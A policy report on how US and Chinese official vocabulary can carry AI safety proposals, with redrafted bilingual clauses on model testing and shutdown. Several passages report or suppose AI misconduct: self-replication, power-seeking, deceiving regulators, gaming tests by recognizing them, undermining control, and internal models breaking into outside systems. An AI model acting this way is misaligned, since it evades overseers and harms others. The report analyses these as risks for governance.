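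Economists define a public good as something anyone can use without leaving less for others. A model published for free download comes close, but a chip does not, because two users can't both have its full capacity. Chinese diplomats use the term more loosely, for a benefit that one country supplies to others. In a 2026 speech, Xi described China as a provider of such goods. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote afterward that AI should be a shared public resource, not a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries, and recommended open source as a way to achieve this.

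China's leaders are still competing, however. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes that, in the same session that produced the "public good" line, Xi stressed the importance of Chinese superiority in AI and the need for better domestic chips and software.

### "People-centered" and "human-centric"

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, issued a declaration with the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) uses a nearly identical adjective, "human-centered", to describe a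 Chinese text, and a translator working from English would naturally choose 以人为本 for either word.

The words around them differ. The Bletchley governments put "human-centric" beside human rights and fundamental freedoms, and mentioned human rights again later in the text. The Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier, sets two preconditions for people-centered AI: 保障社会安全, safeguarding the security of society, and 尊重人类权益, respecting the "rights and interests of humankind". The usual Chinese term for human rights, 人权, does not appear there. Xi's 2026 speech and the official English version of the Action Plan do not mention human rights either.

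Chinese official texts do not always omit human rights. The 2021 Ethical Norms put 以人为本 in the same sentence as respect for 人权, though they also gave priority to the public interest. The Initiative protects some individual interests, such as privacy, and opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief or sex. China has also accepted human rights wording in several international texts, including one it proposed.

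The two governments can agree on the words while disagreeing about what an individual can demand from the state. Beijing has long held that subsistence and development are the primary human rights, which makes a rising standard of living a human rights achievement in itself. Suppose a city uses AI to predict who will commit crimes, and crime falls, but the people the system flags cannot find out why or appeal. A Chinese official could call the system people-centered because it makes residents safer. Many Western lawyers would deny that it is human-centric. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't settle such a case, because its signatories recognized only that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed".

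This disagreement matters little for a proposal about loss of control, because a model that nobody can shut down threatens people under either reading. It matters more when a safety measure involves monitoring users. For example, an agreement might call for AI companies to look for customers who are trying to build biological weapons. If its preamble includes only the term "people-centered" and doesn't mention privacy or human rights, a government could cite the agreement to justify much wider surveillance.

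### The positions beside the terms

The Action Plan and Xi's speech both surround these terms with positions on world politics.

| Position | Action Plan (July 2025) | Xi's speech (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | "Main channel" for digital governance; support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI | An "important role", next to "true multilateralism" |
| National security | No direct complaint, but a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" | All countries should oppose overstretching the concept |
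| Open source | Cross-border communities, shared documentation, open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, safety guidelines | A general call to encourage it |
| Aid to developing countries | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, mutual recognition of safety assessments | 5,000 training places, cooperation centers with six groups of countries, a weather warning system for 30 countries |
| Sovereignty | One of the plan's six principles | Not by name, but a defense of each country's culture |

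Xi's objection to overstretching national security, which he attached to his remarks on safety, is the most awkward position for an American negotiator. Quoting an older Chinese text would not avoid the problem, because in the Initiative China opposed exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that maliciously cut the AI supply chain, in language sharper than anything in the 2025 plan.

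The UN's role is almost as difficult. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Beijing now raises the UN's role in bilateral matters too. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that after the Washington summit of September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the new US-China dialogue an important pathway to "global AI for good and for all". In the same answer he called for a central UN role in AI governance. China has also founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

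A safety proposal could conflict with China's position on open source even if Washington had no objection to it. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it, so some safety researchers want to restrict the release of the most dangerous ones. If a preamble called AI a public good, a Chinese company could cite that wording against any such restriction. A drafter might avoid this conflict by starting from the Action Plan, which limits the open flow of technology to what is "non-sensitive" and calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

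Aid offers an easily missed opening for safety proposals. The Action Plan lists platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments among the things that leading AI countries could do for others. To recognize each other's assessments, countries would first have to compare how they test models, which Western safety institutes also want. Still, the plan's main concern is economic. A China Daily (2025) commentary on the plan puts "aligning AI with development goals" at the center of the six principles. "Aligning" here does not refer to the research problem of alignment. Neither does "alignment" in Xi's call for "alignment and coordination" of strategies, where the Chinese word, 对接, means fitting one country's plans to another's.

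In his third point, Xi said that "humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值) must shape the values of AI. In Chinese, this phrase is an official formulation. The Initiative lists the values as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom, and the party sets them against the "universal values" that it associates with Western political systems. An alignment researcher might use the phrase to mean only that AI should respect what most people care about, without intending that contrast.

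### Two UN resolutions and three summits

In 2024 China and the United States each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's. The two texts are the best available evidence of how these positions fare in negotiation.

The American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), came first, on March 21. The US representative said that her country had worked with more than 120 others on the wording, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution describes good AI systems as "human-centric" and asks governments to encourage testing before release and ways for outsiders to report faults. Its fifth paragraph goes well beyond Bletchley on rights, calling on states to stop using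 AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. China was nonetheless among the 123 co-sponsors, according to the Associated Press' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on July 1. It is about helping developing countries build and use AI. One sentence combines "human-centric" and full respect for human rights with "artificial intelligence for good for all" and a "people-centred" information society. The phrase about a people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society goes back to a UN summit in 2003, so even "people-centred" is not simply a Chinese term here. Unlike the American resolution, China's has no paragraph on ceasing to use unlawful systems.

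China's political positions are recognizable but weaker in the final text. The UN has a "central and coordinating role", but only in development cooperation. The text lists both benefits and risks of open source. Developing countries should receive technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse. The complaint about American restrictions is reduced to concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" and a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment". The phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体), Xi's name for the world order he wants, is in the Initiative but not in the resolution. Other governments could evidently separate the shared terms from most of the positions Beijing attaches to them.

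Neither resolution is binding, both leave out military AI, and both contain little about the dangers that most worry safety researchers, which makes them fairly easy to agree on. *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (Munoz Tellez, 2024) found that the American text recognized some risks, "though not sufficiently". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described the two resolutions as complementary and the American one as "more general", according to the Morning Star.

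China's record at the AI summits is less consistent.

| Text | Main emphasis | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Risks from frontier AI, with "human-centric" AI and human rights | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity; thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI | Attended, did not join | Joined |
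| Paris statement (February 2025) | Inclusive and sustainable AI, "human rights based" and "human-centric" | Joined | Did not join |

China joined the Bletchley statement even though it is full of Western research vocabulary. The text uses "frontier AI" throughout and mentions "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Six months later, China stayed out of a statement with much the same vocabulary, so wording can't explain both decisions. Supporters of borrowed wording could point to Paris, where China joined a statement about digital divides and help for developing countries, written in language close to Beijing's.

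Other causes probably mattered more. Britain had invited China to Bletchley over objections at home, and Xi was about to meet President Joe Biden in California. The Seoul summit came a week after Washington announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors. Almost all the participants in its leaders' session were US partners, and they issued a separate declaration that China had no part in. The ministers also discussed thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, a more concrete subject than anything at Bletchley. Beijing doesn't seem to have published a full explanation. The Chinese company Zhipu signed safety commitments for developers at the same summit, which suggests that the subject itself was not taboo.

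The hosts of the Paris summit had worked to include China, and Xi sent a vice premier. The United States, which had changed government three weeks earlier, refused to sign the summit statement, while Vice President JD Vance was warning against excessive regulation. Britain also declined, complaining that the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. Neither government refused because of a phrase like "AI for good".

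### Which terms a drafter can borrow alone

A term is fairly safe to borrow if the United States and China have both accepted a text that uses it, and if the term doesn't imply that either country must change an existing policy.

"AI for good" is easy to accept, though it adds almost nothing. The Bletchley Declaration uses "for good and for all" twice. Chinese diplomats may still mention the UN whenever they say "AI for good", but a negotiator can accept the phrase without accepting that addition. "People-centered" is also acceptable if human rights appear beside it, as they do in China's own resolution. It would be informative if Beijing refused to repeat wording that it proposed to the UN in 2024.

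"AI for all" is harder to classify. As a general wish, it has the same Bletchley precedent, but in Chinese policy it means access to computing power. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licenses for exports to countries including Malaysia and Indonesia, so a US official who signed a promise of AI for all would soon be told that the rule breaks it. The term is usable if the signatories specify what they will share, such as training for safety testers or warnings about dangerous faults.

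People expect a public good to be open to them, so the term "international public good" implies a policy of open access almost by definition and is best left out of a safety proposal. "True multilateralism", "humanity's common values" and anything about overstretching national security are also best left out. The phrase about national security is a direct criticism of one party to the talks, so even a skilled translation could not make it neutral.

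### The objection about discourse power

Critics of borrowing worry more about repeated use than about any single text. Chinese officials openly say they want to raise the country's international "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to set the terms in which others discuss a subject. One way to do this is through the UN, where a Chinese phrase enters one resolution, often because it is too vague to be worth opposing. Diplomats can then call it "agreed language", which makes it easier to put into the next text. After the phrase has appeared in a few texts, Beijing can present it as the world's view, and a government that objects looks unreasonable.

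Parts of this process are visible in AI policy. When the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in an official newspaper, said that it "embodies the core principles" of two of Xi's initiatives, although the resolution mentions neither. Beijing also had the 2025 Action Plan circulated as a UN document. According to Beijing's summary of the speeches at the 2026 Shanghai conference, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the foreign leaders who spoke and UN Secretary-General António Guterres commended China's contributions and its commitment to AI "for good and for all".

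American diplomats have objected to such phrases before, though not consistently. In March 2017 the United States voted for a Security Council resolution on Afghanistan that included "community with a shared future". A year later China proposed a Human Rights Council resolution that included the same phrase. The United States cast the only vote against it, and its delegate accused Beijing of trying to write its leader's ideas into the language of human rights. In 2020 a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary included the phrase "shared vision of a common future". The United States, Britain, India and several other countries found this too close to Xi's slogan, and the final text refers instead to the common good of present and future generations.

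The more worrying precedent for a bilateral agreement is "new type of great power relations" (新型大国关系), a Chinese phrase to which the Obama administration tried and failed to give an American meaning. Xi promoted the phrase at his 2013 summit with Obama in California. Later that year Susan Rice, the national security adviser, said that Washington wanted to put a "new model of major power relations" into practice, by which she meant managing competition and cooperating where interests met. But the Chinese definition included respect for each side's "core interests", which for Beijing include Taiwan. Allies in Asia asked whether Washington had conceded something. By Obama's visit to Beijing in November 2014, American officials were avoiding the phrase, while Chinese officials went on using it.

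Washington is probably even less receptive now. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies an explicit goal. A proposal that reads like a Chinese document could lose support there before Beijing sees it.

Defenders of borrowing can answer that China also borrows American wording. The United States used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" in March 2024. China's resolution in July used it repeatedly and copied, word for word, the American list of stages in a system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". Nobody concluded that China had let the United States set the terms of debate.

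They can also point out that each of the two failed phrases described a whole political relationship, so accepting the phrase meant accepting a view of China's place in the world. Neither "AI for good" nor a demand that people can always stop an AI system implies such a view. The 2020 dispute also suggests that a contested phrase can be replaced, because the diplomats found a substitute and the declaration went through.

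The objection seems right about phrases closely associated with Xi and much weaker for phrases that come from several sources. Beijing will claim credit even for shared phrases, and no drafting can prevent that. But a drafter can attach the English term to a text that both governments joined, such as the Bletchley Declaration or the two UN resolutions, and define it in the agreement itself, which Obama's officials never did. The Chinese version can still use 以人为本 or 向善, so that an official in Beijing recognizes an approved phrase.

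## Rewriting a safety proposal step by step

After choosing suitable Chinese terms, a drafter still has to fit them into the proposal without losing what it asks for. A text full of approved phrases can read well in both languages yet oblige nobody to do anything. The following procedure helps catch this problem.

1. List five elements of the original proposal: the actor (who must do something), the act, the trigger (what sets off the duty), the timing, and the consequence if the actor does not comply.
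2. For each important word, find the nearest Chinese term and the highest-ranking official source that uses it.
3. Put the shared terms in the preamble and the measurable duties in the operative clauses.
4. Give the Chinese text to a translator who has not seen the English, and ask for a new English version.
5. List the five elements again from the new version and compare the two lists.

Listing the elements often shows that the original was incomplete. For example, the request that developers declare their training compute, and pause training if they cannot show that a model is aligned, has an actor, two acts and a trigger for the pause. But it has no date for the declaration, no length for the pause and no consequence for a developer that ignores it. A translator cannot supply these, so the drafter should add them in English first.

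Official sources usually support some elements of a proposal better than others. For a duty to test models, a drafter can cite Framework 2.0, which recommends "establishing an AI safety assessment system" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie adds that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and elsewhere, so the phrase supports having tests but doesn't specify what they should measure.

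A drafter can quickly check the division between preamble and operative clauses by deleting the preamble and asking whether a company's lawyer could still tell what the company has to do. In operative clauses, 应当 is safer than the shorter 应, because Chinese statutes normally use 应当 for a legal duty, while 应 often just translates "should".

The back-translator has to be independent because anyone who knows the intended meaning will tend to read it into the Chinese. If the back-translation changes an element, the drafter can correct the Chinese or, if no Chinese wording works, change the English so that the proposal is the same in both languages.

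### How much common ground researchers have found

Finding an equivalent is easier if documents from both countries already treat a subject in a similar way. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues tried to measure this overlap in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and coded 430 quotations by the risk or policy approach each one discussed.

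The team rated the overlap between the two sides on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that the two sides partly agreed but differed in important ways, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Policy approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
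| Moderate | Models that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models whose workings people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; poor cybersecurity | Audits by outsiders; registration or licensing; watermarks; evaluations of models; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

This is discouraging for anyone who wants binding safety measures. A duty to declare training compute involves disclosure and is usually a step toward input controls, meaning limits on data or computing power. A penalty for not declaring it is a form of liability. The overlap between the governments is weak on all three, and strong on approaches that require little of anyone, such as inviting experts to meetings. But a weak rating doesn't prove that the governments oppose each other, and the team did not analyze the weak categories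 in detail.

The moderate ratings are more useful to a drafter because the study explains where the two understandings differ. For example, both countries had a form of registration, but with different triggers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. China requires providers to file algorithms that can mobilize society. A very large model that a company uses only in its own laboratory would meet the American trigger but might never meet the Chinese one.

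Tests for chemical risks differ in a similar way. CAICT, the Chinese think tank that tests models, put hazardous chemicals under "content security" (later renamed "bottom lines/red lines"), alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. If an agreement only required "testing for chemical risks", a Chinese laboratory could comply by checking whether the model refuses to give a recipe, while an American one could comply by measuring how much the model helps a novice.

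The ratings are less certain than the table suggests. Two authors rated each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate an inter-coder statistic, which would show how often people coding the same text agree. The team also left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country tells its domestic audience, so the study provides little evidence about what either government would sign.

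The mix of documents is also a problem. The US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, 115 came from companies and only 82 from party and state bodies. Siddiqui and colleagues were largely comparing the American government with Chinese companies, and a company's white paper cannot provide an official formulation.

Some of the material is also out of date. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese material predates TC260's Framework and Xi's remarks on loss of control. The team found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, and a new count would very probably find more. A 2024 TC260 standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted it, so drafters should always check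 the current version.

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the same project, recommends that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep such capabilities from non-state actors. It sets aside subjects that either side would find too sensitive. For companies, it suggests talks on technical standards and on labeling AI-generated content.

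*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) focuses on the most severe dangers. Wasil and Durgin started their Chinese search with 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), which led them to 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They found scientists in both countries who worry about AI that escapes human control or improves itself very rapidly. Because they deliberately searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their findings don't show how common such worries are. They also describe their method as subjective and limited to public sources.

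Their search terms are ones researchers use, and many of the starkest Chinese statements they found come from scientists. The official texts in their sample use plainer wording, which is more useful to a drafter. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". In its 2024 safety requirements for generative AI, TC260 tells providers to be careful with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". A drafter who searched only for 对齐 ("alignment") could easily miss both.

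### How scientists worded their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. The participants publish joint statements in English and Chinese, which show how technical demands are translated when both sides want the same thing. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints both versions of the first statement, from a meeting near Oxford. It was published by CHAI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that was a partner in the event.

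| Subject | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | "immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies | 该系统及其所有的副本须被立即关闭 | None of substance |
| Trigger | Red lines, "if crossed" | 一旦某个人工智能系统超越此红线 | None of substance |
| Developers' duty | They "should demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines | 必须向监管机构证明 | "Must" instead of "should" |
| Regulators' role | "to regulators' satisfaction" | 以获得监管机构的批准 | "To obtain the regulators' approval" |
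| Alignment | "demonstrably aligned" with the designer's intent | 明确地……相对齐 | "Clearly aligned", with no demand for proof |

The demand to shut systems down kept its full meaning in Chinese, because it specifies an act, a trigger and a time, none of which depends on a specialist term. The duty to convince regulators became stricter, because the Chinese wording apparently requires developers to get formal approval, as under a licensing system. The alignment requirement became looser, because a developer could assert that a model is clearly aligned without demonstrating it.

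In March 2024 the scientists met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. The table shows the English text of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) beside the closest wording in Chinese official documents.

| AI systems should not | Term that needs a definition | Nearest Chinese official wording |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or improve themselves without human approval and help | "Explicit" approval | TC260's Framework on AI copying itself; its 2024 requirements on models that self-replicate or self-modify |
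| Act to increase their own power and influence unduly | "Unduly" | The Framework on AI seeking power |
| Help people substantially to design weapons of mass destruction | "Substantially" | Framework 2.0 on the spread of weapons knowledge |
| Carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious losses | "Serious" | The 2024 requirements on AI writing malware |
| Consistently mislead designers or regulators about the other four dangers | "Consistently" | The 2024 requirements on models that deceive humans |

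Each of the five red lines has some official counterpart. But the grammatical subject of each is an AI system, and a government can't hold an AI system to an agreement. The statement separately puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, so a drafter who copied only the list would leave out the party responsible.

The organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. But polite interest in a scientists' statement doesn't commit anyone to it, and China's leaders spoke of bottom lines rather than red lines in the main AI texts that followed.

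The September 2024 Venice statement shows more clearly what a back-translation can catch. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) prints the official Chinese translation above the English. The English summary calls for developers of highly capable models to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, before deploying them. The Chinese summary omits "prior to deploying", so developers must still make the safety case but could do so after release. Later passages require audits before deployment, but a negotiator who borrowed only the summary would leave out the timing requirement.

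"Safety case" appears in three Chinese forms. The summary uses 高度可信的论证 ("highly credible argument"), and the detailed section uses both 安全案例 (literally "safety example") and 安全报告 ("safety report"). A company could write a safety report that only describes its tests, without making an argument. A Chinese reader might also think the three phrases refer to three documents.

The English and official Chinese versions of the April 2026 London statement give different figures for what is at stake. The English version says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese version, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English version also defines "non-state actors" as non-governmental groups and individuals with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines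 them as anyone who acts without a government's authorization. A hacking group that a government has secretly hired is therefore not a non-state actor under the Chinese definition, but arguably is under the English one.

Nobody involved had a reason to mislead, and the translations are otherwise careful. Governments that distrust each other should expect to find at least as many such differences, and can't assume they are accidents.

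The London statement also has the best available template for a clause about slowing down. It calls on governments and developers to set thresholds for cyberattack capabilities that would trigger tests before deployment and "delayed release" (延迟发布), under a binding legal compact. The delay gives people time to assess and repair the model, and need not be permanent. The statement gives the actor, act, trigger and timing, at least in outline, and the Chinese version keeps them. Neither version gives a consequence for a developer that releases its model anyway, so a drafter would have to add one.

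### Illustration: pacing the frontier

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, proposed five results for the AI dialogue planned for September 2026: an emergency line for AI dangers, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a declaration on alignment research and a statement by the two presidents. The redrafts below, which cover the proposals on pacing and alignment research, are illustrations written for this report. Neither government has proposed or reviewed them, and their numbers are placeholders.

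"Pacing the frontier" means moderating how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. The phrase comes from an open letter by more than 1,300 AI company employees, who did not define how pacing would work. In the Center's version, two governments would respond to an undefined threat by taking "steps" at some time in the future, with no consequence if neither does. The Center describes this as a starting point for talks, so the gaps are reasonable, but a drafter has to fill them before any Chinese wording can preserve the content.

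Politics limits how the drafter can write the clause. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In a post, China's state broadcaster CCTV said the talks should separate genuine security threats from "technological competition", and insisted that American rules must apply to American companies first. A usable clause therefore has to treat both countries' companies alike and tie any delay to a specific danger.

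| Element | English redraft | Chinese redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | The shared aim is to ensure that AI is always under human control. The measures below are meant to prevent loss of control, not to restrict either side's technological development. | 双方的共同目标是确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下。以下措施旨在防范失控，不以限制任何一方的技术发展为目的。 |
| Actor and act | Each side will require its developers to test whether a model copies itself without human approval or prevents people from shutting it down. | 双方应当要求本国开发者进行测试，检验模型是否会未经人类批准自我复制，或者阻止人员将其关闭。 |
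| Timing | Developers will complete the tests before they release a model and before they use it to develop other models. | 开发者应当在发布模型之前，以及使用该模型研发其他模型之前，完成测试。 |
| Trigger | If a model does either of these things in an agreed test, the developer will immediately suspend its training, release and use until the model passes a repeat test. | 模型在约定测试中出现上述任何一种行为的，开发者应当立即暂停该模型的训练、发布和使用，直至该模型通过复测。 |
| Consequence | If a developer does not comply, its government will order it to shut the model down and will notify the other side within seven days. | 开发者不遵守上述规定的，其本国政府应当责令其关闭该模型，并在七日内通知对方。 |

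The preamble repeats Xi's wording on human control and loss of control, so Chinese officials can accept it easily. The tests have support from TC260's Framework, which names self-copying as a danger and says that developers test their models. Suspension has much weaker support. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the American research institute MIRI, quotes China's UN ambassador, who spoke in 2023 of keeping the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". That remark is three years old, comes from a diplomat, and does not say who would press the button. No official phrase supports the consequence, so borrowed wording helps least with the most demanding parts of the proposal.

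The timing row covers models that a company uses only internally. A clause that applied only at release would not have covered the July 2026 incidents in which, according to the Center for American Progress, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems.

The redraft still leaves out the idea that gave the proposal its name. It would stop only a model that fails a test. If every new model passes, companies can develop AI as fast as they like, although the letter's signatories were worried about the speed itself. A model might also behave well only because it recognizes the test. A 2025 statement from Shanghai, included in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, warns that some AI systems can already undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

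The shutdown order also cannot stop copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, so for published models only the test before release matters. This would affect China more because its companies publish more of their leading models.

American negotiators might object to the second sentence of the preamble because Beijing could quote "not to restrict either side's technological development" against American chip controls, even though the sentence covers only "the measures below". If that risk is too great, the drafter can delete the sentence without changing any duty, but then the text would do nothing to address suspicions of containment.

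### Illustration: publishing alignment research

The Center also wanted the two governments to declare research on aligning and controlling models a public good, and to commit to publishing the latest results. It argues that better alignment methods give no country a lasting advantage, since keeping them secret only makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable system. The proposed action is clear but has no deadline, and companies rather than governments own most of the research.

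The scientists' statements show why it is risky to borrow the obvious phrase, "public good". Their 2023 Chinese text rendered "global public good" as 全球的共同利益 ("a common interest of the whole world"). The 2024 text used 全球公共产品, which is very close to Xi's phrase for AI, 国际公共产品. The scientists applied the phrase to AI safety (人工智能安全), while Xi applied his to AI itself (人工智能). If someone drops 安全 ("safety"), a statement about sharing safety research becomes support for open access to the technology.

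The older rendering avoids this problem. The Initiative also calls for countries to strengthen "information exchange and technical cooperation" (信息交流和技术合作) in AI governance, another phrase that suits the purpose.

| Element | English redraft | Chinese redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Preventing loss of control of AI is in the common interest of both sides. They will strengthen information exchange and technical cooperation. | 防范人工智能失控符合双方的共同利益。双方将加强信息交流和技术合作。 |
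| Actor and act | Each side will require its developers to publish the methods they use to ensure that people can stop and correct their models. | 双方应当要求本国开发者公布其用于确保人类能够停止和纠正模型的方法。 |
| Trigger and timing | Developers will publish a method within six months of first using it in a released model. | 开发者首次将某一方法用于已发布的模型后，应当在六个月内公布该方法。 |
| Exception | They may withhold details that would help others to break through a model's safeguards. | 开发者可以不公布有助于他人突破模型安全防护的细节。 |
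| Consequence | If either side's developers stop publishing, the two sides will hold consultations within thirty days. | 任何一方的开发者停止公布的，双方应当在三十日内举行磋商。 |

The consequence is deliberately mild. The Center for American Progress thinks American publication might be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people everywhere download. This benefit would disappear if each side could stop publishing as soon as the other stopped.

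However, the redraft leaves out much of the original subject. It covers only methods for stopping and correcting a model, because those connect to the Chinese demand for human control and are easier to recognize from outside. Alignment research also examines whether models are honest, how they form goals and what happens inside them. A drafter could add other methods one at a time, each with its own description. Dropping the phrase "existentially important" also makes the text calmer than its authors intended.

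Critics could also challenge the claim that alignment research gives nobody an advantage. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as alignment research and later helped turn chatbots into successful products. Officials in Washington who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models would probably ask which methods make a model safer without making it more useful. The exception for safeguards doesn't resolve that question, and an exception for anything commercially valuable might leave very little to publish.

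### Ideas without a safe equivalent

Most English safety terms have a Chinese translation, but the translation may have no official backing or may allow a reading that changes the proposal.

| English idea | Nearest Chinese | Problem | What a drafter can write instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing or pacing AI development in general | 暂停 (pause), 放慢 (slow down) | Ordinary words with no approved policy behind them; they invite the containment suspicion | Suspension of a particular model after a failed test |
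| Alignment | 对齐, 价值对齐 (value alignment) | Testers may judge a model by its political values | People can stop and correct the model |
| Safety case | 安全案例, 安全报告 | The demand for a convincing argument may disappear | Evidence that named independent experts must accept before release |
| Recursive self-improvement | 自我改进 (self-improvement) | Experts warn of it, but it could also mean ordinary software updates | Use of a model to develop other models without human approval |
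| Verification | 验证, 核查 | 验证 can mean a laboratory check; 核查 is the arms control term for checks between states | Who may inspect which records, and when |

"Alignment" is the hardest of these terms to replace. It has some standing, since an addendum to Framework 2.0 requires value alignment and ultimate human control, according to China Daily. The scientists' Shanghai statement also pairs 对齐 with human control in its Chinese title. But TC260's requirements for generative AI treat content that violates "core socialist values" as a main security risk, as Wasil and Durgin show. By that standard, a Chinese tester could properly conclude that a model that criticizes the party is misaligned. The substitute in the table avoids this problem but covers only part of what researchers mean by alignment.

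Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help, may become easier to express in official language. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference, reports that Zheng Nanning warned at the conference that this process could lead to loss of control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier. An expert with such access can help make a term official, but a drafter should not treat it as approved until a party or state document uses it.

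A preamble can replace "existential risk", with almost no loss of meaning, with a phrase from Framework 2.0, which already refers to uncontrolled risks that threaten humanity's survival and development. Chinese scholars write 生存风险, but that term has little official standing.

Declaring training compute is a different case, because the Venice statement has a clear Chinese phrase for declaring large training runs, 重大训练运行的申报. Beijing would probably object to giving Washington the figures. A drafter could have developers declare their compute only to their own government. Beijing might accept that, but the United States and China would then each have to take the other's word for the totals.

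## The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, the American and Chinese presidents met in Lima, Peru, and endorsed a sentence about human control over nuclear weapons, a far more sensitive subject than model testing. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published almost the same words. Chinese officials already spoke of keeping AI under human control, but the sentence's history and exact wording make it only limited evidence that a phrase familiar to Beijing can produce an agreement.

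### From the 2022 commitment to Lima

Western governments had used similar wording for two years. In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) committed to keeping humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper they submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which China and Russia also belong. The US government repeated the commitment that October in its Nuclear Posture Review. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, quotes the review: "In all cases, the United States will maintain a human 'in the loop'". A human is in the loop when a process cannot go ahead unless that person acts.

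In February 2023 the State Department tried to spread the idea through a non-binding declaration on military AI, which it presented at a summit in The Hague. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, one of the declaration's guidelines asked all states to keep "human control and involvement" in actions critical to nuclear decisions. The State Department dropped that guideline from the revised declaration of November 2023, which dozens of other governments endorsed but China did not.

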